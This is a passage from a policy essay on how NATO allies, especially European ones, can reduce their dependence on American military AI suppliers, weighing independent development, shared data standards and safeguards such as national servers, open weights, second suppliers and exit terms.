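A target detector's weights are roughly equivalent to the F-35's source code, and labelled pictures of new vehicles are roughly equivalent to the aircraft's mission data. An ally that cannot get unrestricted rights to the weights could still ask for the right to retrain the detector on its own pictures, preferably in its own laboratory.

### Should Europe build its own systems?

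Supporters of European AI argue that Washington can change its policy much faster than Europe can replace a system. An ally that discovers its dependence during a crisis has almost no bargaining power. ICDS, the Tallinn think tank, makes a version of this case. European law offers little help because, as Constantin notes, the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely. A domestic industry would also give European governments an alternative when they negotiate with American companies, even if they still bought American systems.

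An obvious objection to independence is its cost. European armed forces have much smaller AI budgets than the Pentagon, and they would have to pay for data, computing power, skilled staff and testing that an American supplier spreads over many customers. If the European detector were weaker, soldiers would bear the consequences every day to avoid a withdrawal that might never happen.

Europe also has a record of duplicating equipment. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 12 types of battle tank in the EU and one in the United States. AI systems can be harder to combine than tanks. If each of NATO's 32 members built its own system and connected it separately to every other, the alliance would need 496 connections (32 × 31 / 2), compared with 32 if they all used one common interface.

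A European system might not be independent either. It might run on American chips, and France chose an American company to help build its classified AI supercomputer. For most members, a European system would also be foreign-made. In 2023 Poland needed Germany's permission to send its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine, and Germany gave it only after weeks of pressure. Switzerland, which is neutral, refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition, so Germany paid for a new production line at home.

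Seeking independence for every function therefore makes little sense. A headquarters could lose a translation service for a week and manage with human translators, but losing the software that separates friendly aircraft from hostile ones could be disastrous within minutes. Governments should spend most on independence in the functions they could not do without and could not replace quickly. For the rest, an American product with a tested substitute is probably better value than a second-rate national one.

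### Who sets the standards?

NATO's leaders pledged a "warfighting cloud" at Ankara in July 2026, which requires national systems to exchange data in forms the others can use. Integration still conflicts with independence, because the choice of standards will determine how easily a member can replace its supplier.

Suppose a company's private format defines how the cloud records a launcher's position, confidence score and sharing restrictions. A rival would need the company's cooperation to connect its own model, and members that wanted to leave would have to convert years of records. If NATO owned and published the format, any approved supplier could use it. Members might still run the same American model, but they could replace it much more easily.

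NATO's voluntary standardisation agreements can take years to negotiate. Meanwhile, the product that most members already use may become the standard because everyone else has to connect to it, which usually favours the ally with the largest industry. Before signing a contract, smaller members can protect themselves by refusing systems with secret interfaces and by asking a second supplier to prove that it can connect. Common formats also let European and American systems work together, which helps both sides of the argument about independence.

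### What each remedy protects against

Allies have several ways to reduce their dependence, and most guard against only some kinds of change.

| Remedy | Protects best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights held on national servers | Remote shutdown, and the supplier seeing the ally's queries | The ally may still lose its licence, new versions and technical help |
| Open-weight models | Recall of a model that the ally already has | They may perform worse, and the next version may have a stricter licence |
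| Several suppliers | One company's withdrawal | One government may be able to stop them all |
| Frozen versions | Unwanted updates | New threats and unfixed security flaws |
| Contractual exit terms | Sudden departure and disputes over data | A government order may override the contract |
| Jointly owned systems | One member changing the terms alone | An owner may leave or block decisions |

**National servers** would have addressed the Pentagon's original fear. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude on American military systems, but those systems still lost Claude because the US government ordered its removal. For an ally, the supplier's government could also end the licence, forcing the ally to choose between breaking the contract and switching off a working model. Companies may also hesitate to give valuable model weights to a foreign government.

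An ally can usually retrain an **open-weight model** and keep using its copy whatever the supplier later decides. The licence may still forbid military use, as Meta's once did. The ally also needs staff to maintain the model, and it inherits any flaw or hidden behaviour from the original training.

**Having several suppliers** protects an ally most when no single event can remove them all. Suppose each year there is a 3 percent chance that Washington stops all American companies from serving the ally, and a 2 percent chance that any one company withdraws for its own reasons. With one American supplier, the ally has about a 5 percent chance of losing service. Adding a second American supplier lowers this only to about 3 percent. If the second supplier is instead European, with an independent 5 percent risk of being lost, the chance of losing both is about 0.25 percent. These figures assume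 the ally has tested both systems and can switch between them. An untested substitute could take months to approve.

**Frozen versions** keep old test results valid for longer, but they can become less accurate as the battlefield changes. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of familiar vehicles and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. If the enemy starts with only familiar vehicles and replaces a tenth of those remaining with new types each year, the detector will find only about 79 percent of all vehicles after three years. A sensible ally would keep the frozen version available while testing the next one, and switch when the new version did better on the ally's own pictures.

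**Exit terms** can give the buyer time to adjust. They can require a notice period, help with the transition and the return of all data in a usable format. A supplier can also deposit the model's weights with a third party, which releases them if the supplier stops providing the service. In February Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and a week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he promised to supply models at nominal cost during the transition "for as long as we are permitted to do so". A company can keep such a promise only while its government allows it. Careful drafting also does not prevent every dispute. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI in August 2025 and was in conflict with Anthropic within five months.

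**Joint ownership** gives allies a share in decisions as well as a right to use the result. NATO members have jointly owned a fleet of radar aircraft since the 1980s, and the AUKUS partners developed their submarine-detection algorithms together. But owners can still leave, as the United States did in 2025 when it withdrew from a plan to buy new radar aircraft for NATO. The remaining partners then abandoned the purchase. Every owner of a shared AI system should therefore hold a complete copy of the weights, training records and tools, with the right to continue alone.

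For most allies, the cheapest useful combination of safeguards is a tested copy on national servers, a published data format and a second supplier from another country. They can test this by switching off the main system during an exercise. If staff need two days to restore the function with the substitute, commanders can plan for a two-day gap. If staff cannot restore it, even six months' notice of a withdrawal may be too short.
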